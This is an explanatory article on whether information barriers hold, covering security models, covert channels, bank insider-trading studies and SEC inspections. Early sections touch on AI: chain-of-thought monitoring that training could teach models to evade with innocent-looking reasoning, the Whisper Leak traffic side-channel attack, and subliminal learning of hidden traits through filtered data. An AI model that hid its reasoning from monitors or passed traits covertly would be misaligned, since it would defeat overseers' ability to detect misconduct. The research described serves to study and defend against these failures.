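# Can information barriers inside AI organizations and systems hold?

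## What an information barrier is and when it holds

An information barrier is a set of rules, physical separations and technical controls that an organization uses to stop information on one side from affecting the other. Older names for it are Chinese wall, ethical wall and firewall. In the standard case, a bank's advisers learn that a client is about to buy another company, while the bank's traders, often in the same building, trade that company's shares every day. The bank has to keep the plan from the traders, who could otherwise profit from it at the expense of the people they trade with.

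*Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (Poser, 1988), a study of American and British securities firms, describes the "wall" as a metaphor for internal rules and procedures, sometimes with monitoring. US securities regulators first suggested the idea in 1968, when they settled a case against the broker Merrill Lynch, and American securities firms generally had such walls by the mid-1970s. Law firms use a version called a screen, which isolates one lawyer from one matter. Poser notes that a wall can prevent the misuse of information or give the firm a legal defense after misuse has happened. A firm that mainly wants the defense needs a wall that looks good on paper, and Poser suspected that some firms had little more than that.

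### What AI companies want to keep apart

AI companies have also adopted information barriers because of how they build their products. A developer trains an AI model by feeding it a huge number of examples and adjusting its weights when it makes mistakes. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the nodes of the model's network connect, and they store what the model has learned. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to adapt the model to a task or make it more useful in general.

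Developers run benchmarks, standardized tests with a fixed set of tasks, to find out what a model can do. A score measures ability only if the model has not already seen the answers, so careful testers keep some questions out of training as a held-out test set. In *Whisper Leak*, for example, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) built a program to recognize when somebody asks a chatbot about the legality of money laundering. They developed it on 80 phrasings of the question and tested it on 20 others, so that a good score could not come from memorizing particular wordings. When benchmark questions get into the training data, scores rise without any gain in ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this data contamination.

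Many current models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Overseers can read it for signs of misconduct. It stays useful only as long as training does not reward the model for reasoning that merely looks innocent, so some developers try to keep the overseers' judgments of the reasoning out of training.

AI companies want barriers that keep information about tests and monitoring out of training. They also want to keep secrets, such as model weights or the details of a new training method, within the teams that need them. And they want to keep some knowledge out of models. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. One possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data. This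 barrier restricts a model rather than an employee, so the company cannot rely on professional ethics or fear of dismissal to enforce it.

### The Brewer-Nash rule

Most barriers exist as policy manuals. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash turned one into a rule that a computer can enforce. All files about one client form that client's dataset, and competing clients form a conflict class. The computer records who has opened which files. A person may read a client's file only if they have already read another of that client's files or have read nothing in that client's conflict class.

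Suppose a firm advises Bank A, Bank B and one oil company. The two banks are in the same conflict class, and the oil company is alone in another. A new analyst who has read nothing can open any file. Once the analyst opens a file on Bank A, the computer blocks all files on Bank B. The analyst can still read anything else about Bank A, and can also open the oil company's files, having read nothing in that class. If the analyst had started with Bank B, the computer would block Bank A's files instead.

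In symbols, let *x* stand for a file's conflict class and *y* for the client it concerns. The computer grants a request for file *r* if, for every file *c* that the person has already opened,

*x*(*c*) ≠ *x*(*r*) or *y*(*c*) = *y*(*r*).

Nobody can therefore read the files of more than one client in each class, so the firm needs at least as many analysts as its largest class has clients. Here that means two, or more if all the analysts happen to choose Bank A.

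The rule depends on what a person has already read, whereas the military systems of the time gave each person a fixed need-to-know list of the categories their work required. Brewer and Nash illustrate the difference with an employee who falls ill and whose files management wants a colleague to take over. A fixed list shows what the colleague may read but not what they have read, so management cannot tell whether the handover would give one person the secrets of two competitors.

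A rule about reading alone still lets information leak through a shared client's files. If one analyst works on Bank A and the oil company, and another on Bank B and the oil company, as the rule allows, the first can copy Bank A's figures into an oil company file, where the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody who has read one client's files may write to another client's. They exempt only "sanitized" information, which the firm has disguised so that no one can tell which company it came from. The added rule prevents the leak, but an analyst who has read files on both Bank A and the oil company can no longer write to either client's files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that people keep write access only in the early states of such a system, and proposed letting the conflict classes change over time instead.

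A more basic limit is that the computer's table records only what people have opened on the computer, so it misses anything they learn from a conversation in the corridor.

### What it means for a barrier to hold

So information can leak even when the access log is in perfect order. A better test is whether the protected information changed anything on the other side of the barrier. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) calls the absence of such an effect noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

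Their formal version takes a complete history of the commands that users have given to a system. Call it *w*. Now strike out every command that came from group *G*, and call the shortened history *w*′. Group *G* does not interfere with a user *u* if, for every possible history,

what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after *w*′.

Goguen and Meseguer intended the definition to cover manual systems as well as computers, so it also applies to an office or a training run. An information barrier holds if the walled-off side would act the same way even with different protected information. For example, the bank's traders would have made the same trades if the client had been planning to buy a different company, and training would have produced the same model if the test had contained different questions.

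This standard is demanding because it counts every effect of the information, including effects that nobody intended and that carry no readable message. It also requires an inspector, who sees the trades the desk made, to estimate the trades it would have made without the information.

Few organizations want complete noninterference. A bank's senior managers have to supervise both its advisers and its traders, and a testing team has to report its scores to someone. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this with policies under which two groups may affect each other only through a named channel. Such a barrier holds if nothing gets through outside the channel. Their approach does not cover what people can work out, by logic or statistics, from information they are allowed to see, and this matters a good deal in practice.

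### Why blocking messages is not enough

An organization that blocks messages between the two sides can still fail to meet the standard, because information can leak in other ways. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be certain that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. This is the confinement problem. Lampson lists seven ways the program could leak the data, and sending the owner a message is only one of them.

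The program could store the data until its owner next calls it, or write the data to a permanent file or a temporary one that the owner checks at intervals. It could encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It could hold a file open or leave it closed while a second program keeps trying to open it, reading each refusal as a one and each success as a zero. It could also vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, and a program running alongside could read the data from the changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called a path like this a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information. Noise in the channel slows the leak, but a suitable code will still get the data through as long as the effect on the machine is not zero.

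Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson considered such total isolation quite impractical. The alternative was to let the customer decide in advance what goes into the bill and every covert channel, and to have the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. A customer who found that too burdensome could settle for a limit on how much leaks. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize Steven Lipner's 1975 reply as saying that designers can close the storage and billing routes with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

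Covert channels are a current problem for AI services. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, recorded encrypted traffic from 28 commercial language models. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size of each packet, and because the services send answers piece by piece, the sizes and timings form a pattern. Their program learned to pick out conversations about money laundering from this pattern alone. They projected that, with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, the program could find between 5 and 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models. In their tests of defenses, random padding, sending the answer in larger batches, and adding dummy packets each weakened the attack but did not stop it.

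Training may have its own covert channel. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal. The training data didn't mention cats, so screening it for mentions of them would have removed nothing.

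The effect looks fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) produced it in openly available models with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. It vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one set-up, a model that had picked up a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers with the instructions used in fine-tuning and in 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent for a model without any such fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, through a fine-tuning service whose workings OpenAI does not disclose, so other methods might transmit traits too.

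### Three routes of failure

Inside an organization, information crosses a barrier when someone passes it on, when someone who is allowed to see both sides acts on it, or when someone infers it from visible behavior.

The case against the investment bank First Boston is an example of an employee passing on confidential information. According to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which First Boston settled without admitting or denying it, a research analyst there learned in January 1986 that the insurer CIGNA was about to announce a large addition to its reserves. The analyst told the head equity trader, who immediately took steps to sell the bank's CIGNA shares. CIGNA was on the bank's restricted list, which barred the firm from trading the shares on its own account, but the trader did not check their copy of the list. First Boston had also built its headquarters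 so that the elevators did not stop at the mergers department, but Poser remarks that this precaution became irrelevant once the analyst decided to talk.

Blocking communication between two sides of a firm doesn't help if the same person makes decisions for both. Senior managers and risk managers are often "above the wall", meaning they are allowed to see information from both sides, and they cannot set aside what they know from one business when they make decisions for the other. In a small firm, nearly everyone can be in this position.

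People can infer a secret from a firm's actions, even without a talkative colleague or a manager with two roles. When a broker suddenly withdraws its recommendation of a share because it has put the share on its restricted list, attentive customers can guess that the firm has learned something. To prevent this, the SEC said firms should add a share to the list as soon as they take on work likely to bring them inside information, before they receive any. Customers then see the same withdrawal whether or not the firm later receives inside information.

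Failures of all these kinds are hard to detect afterwards. Lampson observed that a program that leaks information generally leaves no sign of it, unlike a program that does its job badly, which produces wrong results. Tuch, in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls*, finds the same difficulty in banks, where information rarely leaves a trace as it spreads, the witnesses are likely to be accomplices, and a trader can attribute a suspiciously good trade to skill or luck.

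Tuch's proposal is in effect a statistical estimate of noninterference. An investigator takes a bank's returns on shares about which some part of the bank had inside information, and compares them with the bank's returns on the rest of its portfolio, with similar firms' returns on the same shares, and with the bank's own returns on those shares when it had no inside information. If the bank beats the market only when it has the information, skill and coincidence are unlikely explanations. The method needs many trades, so it can show that a bank's barrier generally leaks, but not whether it leaked in a particular deal. It also works only where the investigator knows when the bank had the information, as with mergers on which the bank was a named adviser.

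## Bank trading desks: one study that finds leaks and one that finds none

Two teams of economists have tested information barriers inside banks, using confidential trading records from regulators. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber 2023, last revised July 2026) found that German banks traded their borrowers' shares as though the traders knew what the loan officers knew. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang 2024) found no sign that currency dealers passed information to investment funds in the same banking group. The 2026 version of the currency study brings the two results closer together. It adds data from 2018, which show that dealers did share information with those funds until July of that year, when US regulators tightened enforcement.

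### Why a German bank may trade its borrowers' shares

A bank learns a lot about the companies it lends to. Loan contracts commonly require borrowers to report important changes in the business, and a company planning a takeover often asks its bank for the money first. If the bank also trades shares on its own account (proprietary trading), its traders could profit from what its loan officers know.

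In the United States, the Volcker Rule bans most proprietary trading by banks with insured deposits. In 2012 an expert group recommended a similar ban for the European Union, but the member states could not agree on one. The EU relies on barriers inside the banks instead.

Article 14 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids trading on inside information, which Article 7 defines as unpublished information about a particular security that would significantly move its price. Read strictly, this could stop a large lender from trading many of its borrowers' shares, because somebody in the bank often has such information. Article 9 avoids that result by distinguishing the bank, which is a legal person, from the people who trade for it. The bank may trade a borrower's shares while its loan officers hold inside information, as long as it has an information barrier, meaning adequate and effective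 internal arrangements to ensure that its traders do not have that information.

### Joining the trades to the loans

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, collects records of banks' trades, and the central bank, the Bundesbank, collects records of their larger loans. The two agencies had not combined these records for supervision, so neither could easily see whether a bank did unusually well trading its own borrowers' shares. The Bundesbank merged the records for Haselmann and colleagues. The merged data cover 47 banks and 618 listed non-financial companies from 2012 to 2017. They include about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports, takeovers and lawsuits.

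Tuch's proposed test for banks requires the investigator to know when the bank had inside information. Haselmann and colleagues used lending as a stand-in for inside information. They called a bank a company's relationship bank if it was the company's largest lender or had made at least a quarter of its loans. Of the 47 banks, 28 had at least one relationship of this kind, and the five largest banks had 83 percent of these relationships. A loan does not prove that the bank knew about any particular event, so the estimates average over events the bank knew about and events it did not.

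For each bank and event, they measured trading in the 14 days before the news:

net purchases = (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ all the company's shares × 10,000.

The researchers compared the relationship bank's trades with other banks' trades before the same event. They also compared each bank's trades in its borrowers' shares with its trades in other companies in the same industry, to check whether the bank just knew the industry well.

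The clearest results came from unscheduled company news, such as profit warnings, stand-alone forecasts and special dividends. Relationship banks sold more of a company's shares than other banks did before bad surprises and bought more before good ones. The difference between the two was 0.20 basis points, or two of every 100,000 shares in the company. Across all events, scheduled and unscheduled, it was only 0.03 basis points. These amounts are small partly because they include all the times a bank didn't trade, and banks traded before only 19 percent of events.

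The swing grew to 0.31 basis points for surprises that moved the share price by more than 2 percent, and was too small to detect for smaller ones. The banks built their extra positions mainly in the two weeks before the news and had reversed nearly all of them a month later.

### Better than a coin toss

Haselmann and colleagues measured how often banks guessed right by counting what they call suspicious trades. In a suspicious trade, a bank trades in the direction of the news during the two weeks before an event, then trades the opposite way afterwards to take its profit. A bank that chose each direction by coin toss would do this in 25 percent of cases.

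Banks that had not lent to the company had a rate of 25.8 percent around surprises that moved the price by more than 2 percent, so these events were almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. The rate for relationship banks was 6.2 percentage points higher, or about 32 percent.

If traders with inside information always got both steps right, and traders without it did as well as those at banks that made no loan, the extra 6.2 points would mean that about one in twelve of the relationship banks' trades was made with inside information. The true share may well be higher, because informed traders also make mistakes. Even so, most of the trades could have been innocent, and a supervisor who looked at one successful trade would have had little basis for calling it a leak.

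For 33 of the banks, Haselmann and colleagues could value every trading position daily from 2014 to 2017, as the banks themselves do. The banks made about €400,000 more per quarter on each borrower's shares than on the shares of a company they didn't lend to. With an average of 11 borrowers, that comes to €4.4 million per bank per quarter. When the economists compared the same bank's profits on the same company with and without a lending relationship, the estimate doubled to €800,000, though with less statistical certainty. The banks lost a little on average on companies they didn't lend to.

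### Skill or secrets

A bank that lends to chemical companies may know the industry well enough for its traders to do well in the borrowers' shares without hearing anything from the loan officers. Much of the study is an attempt to rule out this explanation.

The banks' advantage was larger before surprises than before events an analyst can prepare for, such as a scheduled earnings report, where skill should help most. Haselmann and colleagues also followed the same bank's trades in the same company over several years, and detected no advantage before the bank became a main lender or after that relationship ended. Skill would be unlikely to follow that pattern, because it takes time to build and should outlast a loan. During a relationship, the advantage was about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when the bank had recently asked the company for detailed financial information.

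The study's most persuasive test concerns companies that the bank didn't lend to. Suppose company A plans to buy company B, which doesn't borrow from A's bank. The bank may still know about the deal because A needs money for it. If the bank's traders are hearing about A's plans, they should do well in B's shares only before news that involves both companies, whereas traders who are simply good at trading B's shares should do well before all of B's news.

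Before joint events, about three quarters of which were mergers and acquisitions, the probability of a suspicious trade in B's shares was about 20 percentage points higher. Before B's other news, the same banks showed no detectable advantage. The 20-point estimate comes from relatively few events, so the contrast between the two kinds of news matters more than the exact figure. Trading skill seems an unlikely explanation for that contrast, because it should also help the banks before other news, such as a profit warning from B.

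These tests make expertise unlikely to be the main explanation, but they rely on inference from trades and do not show whether anyone passed on information, or who told whom.

### How risk managers could carry information

Traders could hear secrets from loan officers in private, or at meetings that staff from both sides attend. Haselmann and colleagues also propose that information could reach traders through the bank's risk managers, without traders and loan officers talking to each other. Banking rules require German banks to manage risk centrally, so that the combined risk from lending and trading does not go unnoticed. Risk managers therefore oversee both sides of the information barrier and set limits on both loans and trading positions.

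Suppose a bank's trading desk has bet that a company's shares will fall, and the company tells the bank's loan officer that good news is coming. A careful risk manager who learns this will expect a loss and may cut the desk's limit for that share. The trader then has to buy shares to close the bet, and may guess why. Even a trader who guesses nothing has bought before good news because of something the loan officer knew. The barrier has therefore failed the standard of noninterference, which requires that protected information change nothing on the other side, even though nobody has told a secret.

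The researchers had no data on limits, so they looked at banks' positions 15 days before a surprise. Relationship banks that had bet against a borrower bought heavily before good news, which reduced or closed the bet. Those that owned the borrower's shares sold before bad news. Banks without a position did not start betting against a borrower before bad news, though a trader with a tip might have done so.

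This pattern fits the risk-management explanation, but a direct tip could also lead a trader to close a losing bet. Limits cannot easily explain why banks that already owned a borrower's shares bought more of them before good news, because a tighter limit would not make a trader do that. Risk management may be one of several ways information leaks.

If it is a route, the bank cannot close it by following the rules more carefully, because financial stability rules require somebody to combine the information from both sides, while insider trading rules require the two sides to act separately. Haselmann and colleagues note that large American financial groups face the same conflict.

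### Signs of concealment

If a bank leaked information by accident through a trading limit, it would have no reason to hide its trades. Haselmann and colleagues therefore looked at how the banks traded and found some patterns that suggest intent.

Relationship banks built their suspicious positions from many small trades. After controlling for position size, they were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely than other banks to use an above-median number of trades. A bank's trading pattern in a company's shares also changed when its lending relationship with that company began or ended. Small trades attract less attention from supervisors, but they also move the price less, which benefits a trader who expects the price to jump. The pattern is therefore better evidence that the traders knew something than that they were hiding it from BaFin.

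The advantage also disappeared before news that moved the price by more than 10 percent. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin disclosed from 2012 to 2017 concerned moves of that size, so banks may have avoided the trades most likely to get them caught. Or the largest shocks may often surprise the company too, in which case its bank has nothing to leak.

Other traders apparently did not trust the banks' information barriers. In over-the-counter deals, where each side knows whom it is trading with, relationship banks paid about one cent more per share when they bought a borrower's stock and received about one cent less when they sold it. This cost them between a fifth and a quarter of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. The banks were also more likely to build positions on exchanges, where trading is anonymous, before large positive surprises.

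### Currency dealers and their sister funds

Lee and colleagues studied a different barrier, the one between currency dealers and investment funds owned by the same banking group. Investment funds trade currencies through dealers, most of which belong to large banking groups. A dealer sees its clients' orders and has its own analysis, so it may know before others where an exchange rate is heading. Many of these groups also own investment funds that could profit from this knowledge. The groups keep their dealers apart from these funds with measures such as separate entrances, soundproof partitions and recorded communications.

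The data came from the Bank of Israel, which collects records of nearly all trades in the Israeli shekel. The 2024 version of the study used about 20 million trades from January 2019 to March 2024, by dealers in 46 groups and by 7,775 funds. Foreign regulators, above all the SEC, enforce barriers between dealers and their sister funds, but Israel does not. A bank therefore did not incriminate itself by reporting suspicious trades to the Bank of Israel, so it had little reason to falsify its reports.

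The data don't show when a dealer learned something valuable, so Lee and colleagues assumed that it likely had when it made a trade among the largest 0.1 percent of its own trades. They then checked whether its sister funds also suddenly traded more. To check the assumption, they repeated the test around ordinary trades and found no response, even among firms that do share information.

Sister funds might also trade more because of public news that affects everyone. The study deals with this by using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another group that the suspected cause should not reach. The comparison group here consists of unrelated funds, which have no common owner with the dealer and never trade with it. If *S* is the average daily trading volume of the sister funds and *U* that of the unrelated funds, the estimated effect of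 the dealer's information is

(*S* after − *S* before) − (*U* after − *U* before).

The study measures volume in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each fund's trading normally varies from day to day. Suppose that around the large trade, volume rises by 0.9 standard deviations at the sister funds and by 0.2 at the unrelated funds. Public news can account for 0.2 of the sister funds' rise, and the remaining 0.7 is the sign of a leak.

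The method would still mislead if the dealer and its sister fund learned the same thing from a shared source, such as a research service. Some sister funds would then probably react before the dealer had finished arranging its very large trade. Lee and colleagues checked the five trading days before each event and found no such early rise.

### A test that could find leaks

A result of zero means little unless the test can find information sharing where it exists. Lee and colleagues also applied the test to two groups where sharing was likely. Dealers often give information to independent funds that trade with them regularly, so these funds should respond to a dealer's large trades. Funds in the same banking group usually have no barrier between them, so they should respond to each other's trades.

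Both groups did. The researchers excluded any trading partner that traded with the dealer on the day of the event or in the next five days, to make sure that the partners' response was not just the other side of the dealer's own trades.

| Whose trading the study measured | Whose large trade set the event | Barrier between them | Response on the day, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds | A dealer in the same group | Yes | None detected (95 percent upper limit 0.53) |
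| Funds | A dealer they often trade with | None, but separate owners | +0.76 |
| Dealers | A fund in the same group | Yes | None detected (95 percent upper limit 0.082) |
| Dealers | A fund they often trade with | None, but separate owners | +0.18 |
| Funds | Another fund in the same group, with no dealer in common | No | +1.80 |

The last row suggests what might happen without barriers. Funds with the same owner responded more than twice as strongly as a dealer's outside trading partners. Lee and colleagues inferred that dealers and sister funds would also share information if barriers didn't stop them. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't observe this directly, and two funds may have more use for each other's information than a dealer and a fund do.

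The zero result for sister funds does not rule out a fairly large leak from dealers to funds. It excludes only responses above 0.53 standard deviations, which is 70 percent of the trading partners' response. The limit from funds to dealers is 0.082, more than six times tighter. But the trading partners' response was also smaller in that direction, so the limit still allows a leak almost half as large as theirs.

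The study's averages over the whole period after a large trade rule out even less. Sister funds' average response was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.20, so the data are compatible with a response larger than the trading partners' average of 0.15. The estimates for the opposite direction are also imprecise, but less so. The imprecision arises partly because most funds rarely trade shekels. The median fund made 18 trades in five years, and the researchers had to drop most of the dealers' large trades because there were too few funds to compare.

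One subgroup's results also do not fit Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the barriers held whether or not a dealer and its sister fund specialized in the same kind of trade. Among firms that specialize in swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later, the response was 1.95 standard deviations from sister funds and 0.45 from dealers. Both are statistically significant. With so many subgroups, one may stand out by chance, but chance is a less convincing explanation when the effect appears in both directions.

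### What the newest version changes

The 2026 version, accepted by the *Journal of Financial Economics*, covers 25 million trades from 2018 to 2024. According to Nathan's summary, it compares the periods before and after July 2018, when the SEC tightened enforcement around the dealer subsidiaries of banking groups. JD Supra's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions* describes a case the SEC settled on July 23, 2018, against a broker-dealer that had failed to maintain and enforce policies against misusing inside information. That settlement may be the change the study refers to.

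Before July 2018, dealers shared information with sister funds and trading partners. Afterwards, they stopped sharing it with sister funds but continued sharing it with trading partners. Sister funds' profits on days when the dealer probably had valuable information fell by 99.0 percent.

This is stronger evidence than the 2024 version offered. A test that finds no leak may just be too weak to detect one, but the new version finds a leak between dealers and sister funds and then finds that it ends. Dealers kept sharing information with their trading partners, so only the relationship that the SEC was policing changed. If dealers had stopped receiving useful information, or if exchange rates had begun to absorb news too quickly for anyone to profit, the trading partners should have lost their advantage too.

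Some side effects support the same conclusion. Nathan reports that after July 2018, exchange rates took longer to reflect new information, and trading costs fell for sister funds and rose for other funds. The lower costs would make sense if other traders had previously charged sister funds extra because they feared the funds had inside knowledge, as they seem to have done with the German banks.

### The earlier evidence

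Of the nine earlier papers that Lee and colleagues list, eight also reported evidence of breaches. None of the nine used data from after 2013. Massa and Rehman (2008), for example, found that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from banks in the same group as the funds. Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that institutional investors who took part in a company's loan did unusually well in its shares around major changes to the loan's terms.

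The exception is *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* by Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012). They studied investment banks advising on corporate deals and found little evidence that the banks' clients or market-making desks traded on inside information before takeovers or earnings announcements. They had records of individual trades, and argued that the coarser data used in many earlier studies, the holdings that large investors disclose each quarter, had made leaks look more common than they were.

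The German results weaken that argument, at least as a general one, because Haselmann and colleagues also had data on individual trades and found leaks. But Griffin and colleagues studied clients and market makers, who buy and sell to serve customers, while the German study covered trading for the bank's own account, where the bank keeps all the profit. The German banks' reports did not reliably separate market making from proprietary trading, so the researchers combined the two. They got similar results when they left out the trades that banks had labelled as market making.

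### Why the two studies disagree

In 2024 Lee and colleagues suggested that timing might explain the difference. The German data cover 2012 to 2017, when the United States was still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The new version of their paper supports this idea, because their method now finds leaks before July 2018. Two quite different methods therefore find leaks in the earlier period. The evidence is limited, since the currency data include at most half a year before that date. The German data end in 2017, so they can't show whether German banks have stopped leaking since.

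Enforcement is the most plausible reason timing would matter. A German law passed in 2013 gave banks with large trading businesses until July 2016 to move proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the reform. The law had many exceptions and kept risk management centralized, so it was a weak test of separation. Still, formally reorganizing the banks did not stop the leaks in Germany, while closer policing seems to have stopped them in the currency market. The SEC can fine a firm for a poor barrier even without evidence that anybody misused information. BaFin had to find suspicious trades without the loan records it needed to narrow its search.

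The studies may also disagree because they involve different kinds of information. A loan officer's knowledge of a coming takeover can stay valuable for weeks, which gives a trader time to act on it in small steps. A currency dealer's knowledge is usually worthless within days, so a sister fund has to use it quickly and visibly, which makes leaks from dealers to funds easier to police. This difference cannot explain the disagreement alone, because the dealers did leak this short-lived information before July 2018.

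Large banking groups generally have a shared risk manager, but this could affect the two cases differently. The German traders invested the bank's own money, so its risk managers had to set limits on their positions. A fund mostly invests its clients' money, so its parent bank's risk managers have less reason to interfere. If much of the information in Germany leaked through these limits, the same barrier could leak between loan officers and traders but hold between dealers and funds. Neither study can test this because neither has data on limits.

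Finally, the two methods can detect different kinds of leaks. The German study measures the direction of trades and adds up small advantages over thousands of events, so it can detect leaks that affect only a minority of trades. The 2024 currency study tests for a jump in total volume within days of a large trade. A fund's volume would not rise if a tip led it to sell the amount it would otherwise have bought, and would hardly rise if the fund spread its trades thinly over several weeks. The test could therefore have missed sister funds that behaved like the German banks. The fall in profits in the 2026 version is harder to dismiss, because a fund that switches from buying to selling on a good tip makes money even if its volume stays the same. But that figure covers only the days when the dealer probably had valuable information, so it could miss profits that a fund made slowly.

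## How US regulators inspected the barriers at 19 brokers

The SEC can fine a broker for a poor information barrier under Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. This law requires brokers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. Such information is unpublished, and a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to trade. Whether a broker's policies are reasonably designed depends on the nature of its business.

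A broker can violate Section 15(g) by having no policy for part of its business, by letting a policy go out of date, or by failing to enforce a good one. The SEC does not have to prove that any information got through the barrier or that anyone traded on it. A leak does not by itself prove a violation, because a dishonest employee can get around a reasonable barrier.

In September 2012 the SEC's staff published a summary of inspections of the information barriers at 19 brokers. The SEC had examined six of the largest firms. The New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, had examined the other 13. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2012) described the summary as the SEC's first comprehensive statement on these controls in more than two decades. The summary gave brokers a good idea of what future inspectors would look for, although, as Morrison & Foerster's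 *Good Walls, Better Compliance* points out, it was not an order or a formal finding.

### Following information through a firm

Proskauer, another law firm, described the staff's observations in detail. The observations amount to a method for inspecting a barrier by following inside information from when it enters the firm to when somebody reviews a suspicious trade.

An inspector begins by mapping where the information comes in. The obvious sources are companies that the broker advises on mergers or lends to. Others include large investors, customers who are corporate insiders, and the broker's own research and trading groups. The information then spreads to support staff in IT, operations and credit, and to outsiders involved in the deal. Some brokers had controls for investment banking but did not review trading when the information arrived another way, for example through an employee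 who sat on a public company's board.

The next step is to check how inside information reaches the control room, the compliance unit that records who holds such information and monitors related trading. When bankers report a new deal, the control room decides whether the information is material and, if so, puts the company on a watch list. Traders may still trade the company's shares, but the control room reviews those trades. Firms keep the watch list confidential because a trader who saw a new name on it could guess that news was coming. A restricted list, such as the one First Boston's head trader failed to check, bans the firm's own trades in the companies on it.

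A watch list only works if companies go on it promptly. Some firms waited to list a company until a client had formally hired them, although their bankers could have known about the deal for some time. Others took a company off the list when the deal became public, even though they were still working on it and could still learn more. Some had no way to notice when bankers revived a deal they had dropped. When the control room decided that information was not material, some firms did not record the reason, so an inspector could not judge whether the decision was sensible.

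The inspectors then looked at who could reach the information. Most of the firms had written need-to-know policies and kept lists of the people working on each deal. Firms with better controls used software that opened deal files only to approved staff, blocked remote log-ins and prevented people from copying files to removable storage. Physical separation was less reliable. Some firms put their bankers behind key-card doors but gave them glass walls, so passers-by could see confidential material. Some IT and operations groups that supported the bankers had no physical barrier around them.

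A firm that records who had confidential information, and when, can look for trades that match those records. According to the SEC (2012), brokers often monitored which employees had opened confidential electronic files, and checked that only authorized staff had access to sensitive areas and networks. When they reviewed trading, they looked for suspicious patterns, such as an account that traded several companies on the watch list, or one that had never traded a company's shares before. Some firms also reviewed trades in loans, bond options and credit default swaps, which pay out if a company fails to repay its debts. A review of share trades alone could miss a trader who used confidential information to profit from these other products.

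Lastly, the inspector reads how the firm closed its alerts. Proskauer reports that the staff wanted at least a short explanation of why the reviewer had cleared a trade, and did not accept a bare note that somebody had reviewed it. They also criticized firms that cleared trades without independent confirmation, or without checking whether the account had built up its position as the deal progressed.

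### What the records missed

This method relies on records, but the inspectors found that a lot of contact went unrecorded. People with inside information often talked informally with people who sold or traded shares. Firms considered these conversations too numerous to document, so they relied on general prohibitions and on employees to report themselves. The SEC's staff were concerned about this but did not recommend a solution.

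Another gap was that some firms did not record when senior executives above the wall received inside information, or monitor what they did afterwards. Many of these executives also managed sales and trading, so they could influence a trading decision without sharing that information with a trader, much as the risk managers at German banks might have done.

Some omissions would have been much easier to fix. A firm sometimes has a legitimate reason to tell a trader a secret, such as getting an opinion on the price of a deal. This is called bringing the trader over the wall. In some cases the firm documented the conversation but did not specifically review the trades that followed, even though it knew who had received the information, when, and about which company.

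Email reviews had similar gaps. Some firms did not read the emails of their IT and compliance staff, who can have access to secrets from across the firm. Others checked only the names of senders and recipients, or ignored internal chat rooms. Firms also shared deal documents with outsiders through virtual data rooms, which are websites that log each visitor. They did not always keep the logs after the deal closed, so a later investigator might have no way to find out who had seen which documents.

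The staff said they would look at these informal practices again in future examinations, according to Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough*. Two later enforcement cases involve several of the same weaknesses.

### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas ran two businesses and told customers it kept them apart. One executed trades for large investors, usually for a commission, and the other traded for Virtu's own profit. The separation mattered to customers because large investors often spread an order over several days. If Virtu's own traders saw that a customer had been buying a share all Monday, they could buy it early on Tuesday and profit when the customer's next purchases pushed up the price.

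In *Virtu Financial Inc. and Virtu Americas LLC* (2023), the SEC alleged that Virtu's own traders could see the details of customers' completed trades, including customers' names, from about January 2018 to early April 2019. Practically anyone at the company could allegedly open the database that held this information with one of two generic usernames and passwords, which employees knew and shared widely. The SEC also accused Virtu of misleading customers, including by telling some that only employees who needed the data could see it.

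According to Investment Executive, the SEC alleged that Virtu also did not track who had opened the data and so could not determine whether its traders had used it. With a shared password, even a complete log would show an inspector only that somebody had logged in. The Brewer-Nash rule would fail too, because the computer could not identify the person requesting access.

Virtu settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and to obey a permanent order not to violate Section 15(g), and a federal court entered the judgment on December 2, 2025 (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025). The SEC dropped all its other claims, including the claim that Virtu had misled customers.

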